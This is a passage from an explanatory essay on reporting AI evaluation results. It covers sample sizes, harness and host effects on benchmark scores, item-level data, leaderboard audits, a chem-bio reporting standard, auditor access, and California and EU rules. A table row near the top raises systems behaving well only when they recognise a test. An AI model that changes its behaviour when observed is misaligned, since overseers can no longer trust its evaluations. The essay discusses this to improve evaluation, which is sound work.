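| Untested inputs | Nobody tried some kinds of request | Readers can't see which kinds somebody did try |
| Recognition of tests | Good behaviour may depend on the test | The system's remarks about being in a test are missing |

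For example, "no leaks found" might be based on 100 tasks or 100,000. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the leak rate of 3% for 100 tasks and 0.003% for 100,000, but a reader who doesn't know *n* can't use it. A rank doesn't give such a limit, however many trials the evaluator ran.

The summary also leaves out the kind and severity of each failure, and its readers can't ask a follow-up question. Someone with Ash's transcripts but no access to Ash could still notice the shared surnames, but couldn't find out whether adding an account number stops the leaks.

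## What must a report contain for a reader who cannot run the system?

Someone who can't run a system can't ask it follow-up questions, so the report has to include everything needed for the decision. Depending on the decision, that can be just two numbers or more than a thousand transcripts.

### Three decisions

| Decision | Least the report must contain |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two systems | How many tasks each system solved that the other didn't, and the total number of tasks |
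| Decide whether one system is good enough | Its score and the number of tasks, to compare with a pass mark chosen beforehand |
| Judge whether a severe failure is rare enough | What counted as a failure, how many occurred in how many trials, and how the evaluator chose the trials |

All three decisions also require tasks that resemble the reader's own, and a description of the system's version and set-up.

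Two average scores can be too little for choosing between two systems, even with the number of tasks. Suppose A solves 400 of 500 tasks and B solves 380. If *b* is the number that only A solved and *c* the number that only B solved, the standard error of A's lead is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

| | Similar systems | Dissimilar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only by A | 30 | 90 |
| Solved only by B | 10 | 70 |
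| A's lead | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 1.5 to 6.5 | −0.9 to 8.9 |

The average scores are the same in both columns, but only the first column gives good evidence that A is better. If A came first among many candidates, the reader also needs a rank interval or a corrected score.

A reader can decide whether a system is good enough without seeing any rival's score. Suppose the housing office needs a system that finishes at least 85% of account tasks. Ash finished 88 of 100, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%, so its true rate might be below 85%. If it had finished 880 of 1,000, the interval would be about 86% to 90%, and the office could accept it.

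Ruling out rare failures takes far more trials. If the office handles 20,000 account tasks a year and can tolerate an average of one leak a year, the 3/*n* rule requires about 60,000 trials without a leak. If the evaluator designed the trials to provoke leaks, the report must also include how common such tasks are in ordinary use. A supplier is unlikely to run 60,000 trials for one housing office, so the office may do better to have a clerk approve every file before it goes out.

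### How much the set-up matters

A score describes a model together with everything used to run it. Epoch AI measured the effects of several parts of the set-up and collected other people's figures for the rest. The table below also includes scores for different hosting companies from The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
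|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness setting | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| Agent software | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Agent software | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| Software interface to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points |
| Hosting company | GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond | below 40% to about 80% |

The differences between prompts weren't statistically significant. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI changed nothing. The agent software, or scaffold, had a larger effect.

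Hosting companies made the largest difference. Some returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. The range in the table therefore exaggerates how much published scores vary, but a customer of the worst hosts would have received the same empty answers.

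Most published results leave out the host. In the archive that accompanies *Every Eval Ever*, it is missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows. The archive's 31 reporting formats contribute very different numbers of rows, but even when each format counts equally, the host is missing from 73% of rows on average.

These omissions may do little harm on simple tests. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with independent runs, most matched closely. Agent tests have more parts that can differ, so readers have more reason to be careful with them.

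ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how much the test set-up can change a score. On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. An adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort the tester selected. OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

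The table in ARC Prize's *Results* gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each entry, without naming the set-up. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and omits Astra's 62.7% on the standard set-up. Entries dated November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. A reader can't tell from these figures how either model would do on the standard set-up, or which would score higher.

ARC Prize argues that the standard set-up compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its maker's own features. A buyer who will use those features should look at the adapted score, but can do so only if the report identifies it. ARC Prize has promised to label both scores on its leaderboard.

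### A rating that nobody can rebuild

A reader may also want to check a rating by recalculating it. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) ranks 18 models by how much stiff, repetitive prose they write. Its prompts, all 19,928 outputs and the scoring code are public, so anyone can recompute the main score or give its parts different weights.

Their website also asks visitors which of two texts is "sloppier" and turns the votes into Elo ratings. The website's counter shows 1,587 votes. Each vote should add one result to the records of two models, making 3,174 results, but the records contain only 2,914. Votes on models outside the study or a limit on votes per visitor might explain the difference. The vote log is unpublished, so Roongta and colleagues couldn't rebuild the ratings to check.

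Publishing the missing totals wouldn't be enough for a reader to rebuild the ratings, because this type of Elo rating changes after each vote and depends on the order of the votes. Older votes also lack a record of which texts the visitor saw, so nobody can find out what voters disliked about those texts. Roongta and colleagues treat the ratings only as a rough check on their main score.

### Publishing the result on every question

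For several years, researchers have called for evaluation results to be published item by item. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) recommended releasing a model's results on every test instance, according to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute.

Results for individual questions can expose faults in a test that an average hides. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes a set of puzzles meant to test simple deduction, such as working out what Emily is afraid of if Emily is a wolf and wolves fear mice. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups largely matched the correct answers. Nearly all the puzzles with the answer "wolf" were in one group, and all those with "sheep" were in another. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to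 name.

Item-level results can also show that a low score came from a technical fault. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the answers with the official records. On one reasoning test, the Pythia model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, but in the rerun it produced answers, some of them correct. A reader who saw only the official average would have mistaken the fault for a lack of ability.

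Publishing these results doesn't require running any model again, but someone has to convert, check and upload them, and people have to maintain a shared archive for years. The archive can save money by letting others reuse results instead of repeating runs. *Every Eval Ever* conservatively estimates that repeating the runs already in its collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The main objection to publishing test questions is contamination, because developers may train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out known questions, and that evaluators can hold some back, check who gets access or delay publication. Filtering depends on the developer's honesty. Delay is safer, but the buyer may have to choose before the evidence arrives. Evaluators could instead keep the questions private and publish, by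 question number, whether each system answered correctly. The buyer could then calculate the interval for A's lead over B, but couldn't tell whether the questions resemble their own work.

Privacy is another objection when the test items are real people's records, and protecting it can make the data misleading. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two programs, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. Removing or altering details in individual records could greatly increase the auditors' errors in estimating how results differed between groups of people. An accurate summary may therefore be better evidence than records altered to protect privacy.

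### Audit trails for leaderboards

Even complete results are of little use if the test marks correct answers wrong. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an *audit trail*. It would record how people checked the tasks and what they removed, any requirements the tests enforce but the tasks don't mention, the precautions against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a separate score for that part.

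Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024 as a more reliable test of coding. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending it, partly because the benchmark rejected some correct answers, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew that recommendation too.

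OpenAI published the 30% figure but not the list of broken tasks, so readers can't correct the scores. If a model passed 60 of 100 tasks and 30 of the 100 were broken, its score on the 70 sound tasks could be anywhere from 43% (30 of 70, if it passed every broken task) to 86% (60 of 70, if it failed them all). With the list of broken tasks and the model's result on each task, a reader could calculate the exact figure.

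An audit trail takes a lot of work to produce because experts have to read the tasks. In OpenAI's review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. Publishing the findings also shows developers which hidden requirements to satisfy, so a benchmark may need new tasks afterwards.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but didn't describe the tasks or how they were checked. Companies have good reasons to keep such tasks secret, since publishing them could spoil the test or reveal a customer's code. But they could still say how many tasks there are, what kinds they are, and how they were checked.

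### A checklist for dangerous abilities

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It has 28 criteria in six groups, though some apply only to certain kinds of test.

To help a reader decide whether a model is safe enough, the developer should say in advance which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent. The report should give the number of questions, the uncertainty and a human score for comparison. It should also say which safeguards were active, because a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. If it only refused, someone who finds a way around the safeguards could still get the information.

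The other groups cover marking, methods of getting the model's best performance and the interpretation of the results, none of which a single score can convey. Developers should mention any notable disagreements about what the results mean, and say how long people had to interpret them before release.

Some of these details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute. The developer then publishes a statement from that body. Several developers already share many details with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). This protects the information, but the public has to trust the independent body.

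STREAM comes with a three-page template to reduce the work of reporting, which helps because companies often prepare these reports under intense time pressure. But STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough report on a poor test could meet every criterion.

### What auditors can establish with more access

An auditor can examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. The value of that conclusion depends on what the auditor was allowed to see. Zaccour and colleagues describe a classification by Casper and others that distinguishes four kinds of access.

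| Access | What the auditor can do | Example of what it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | How often the system fails on the auditor's own inputs |
| Grey-box | See some of the inner workings, such as the probability of each token | How close the system came to a failure that didn't happen |
| White-box | Examine the whole model and retrain it | Whether a little training brings out an ability the system doesn't normally show |
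| Outside-the-box | Read the developer's methods, documents and internal tests | How many versions the developer tried before publishing a score |

An auditor with outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents and other information about a system, may not be able to query the system at all. A thorough audit needs both documents and testing, because documents can reveal selective reporting that no amount of testing would expose, and testing can expose failures that the developer never recorded.

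According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), outside researchers and users usually have only black-box access. Trusted third-party auditors tend to get grey-box access, regulators grey-box or white-box, and the company's own teams white-box. The people with the most access are therefore usually the least independent.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at how it manages risk. At the highest level, auditors could rule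 out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to expire when those conditions change. A reader should therefore look for the date and version of the system as well as the level of assurance.

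The usual argument against deep access is that it would expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. With the second method, the auditors would themselves rely on a coarse summary.

An auditor who depends on a company's fees also has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and exploring other ways to pay auditors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI systems, so they may gain if audits become common.

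### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires summaries. Developers of the largest models must publish a report with each new model if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

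Neither summary has to include test questions, item-level results or transcripts. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more of the underlying evidence, but most of it goes to a regulator. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to give the European Commission's AI Office all relevant evaluation results and an account of how they ran and scored the tests. They also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

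Five samples can illustrate what a test involved but can't show that a failure is rare. If a model behaved badly in 10% of its answers, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five showed it. It is therefore important that readers have the right to ask for more samples.

The public sees much less. Under the code, companies publish a summary of their report where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information. Neither SB 53 nor the code entitles a buyer to the item-level results or the number of trials, so the housing office would have to ask for them in its contract.
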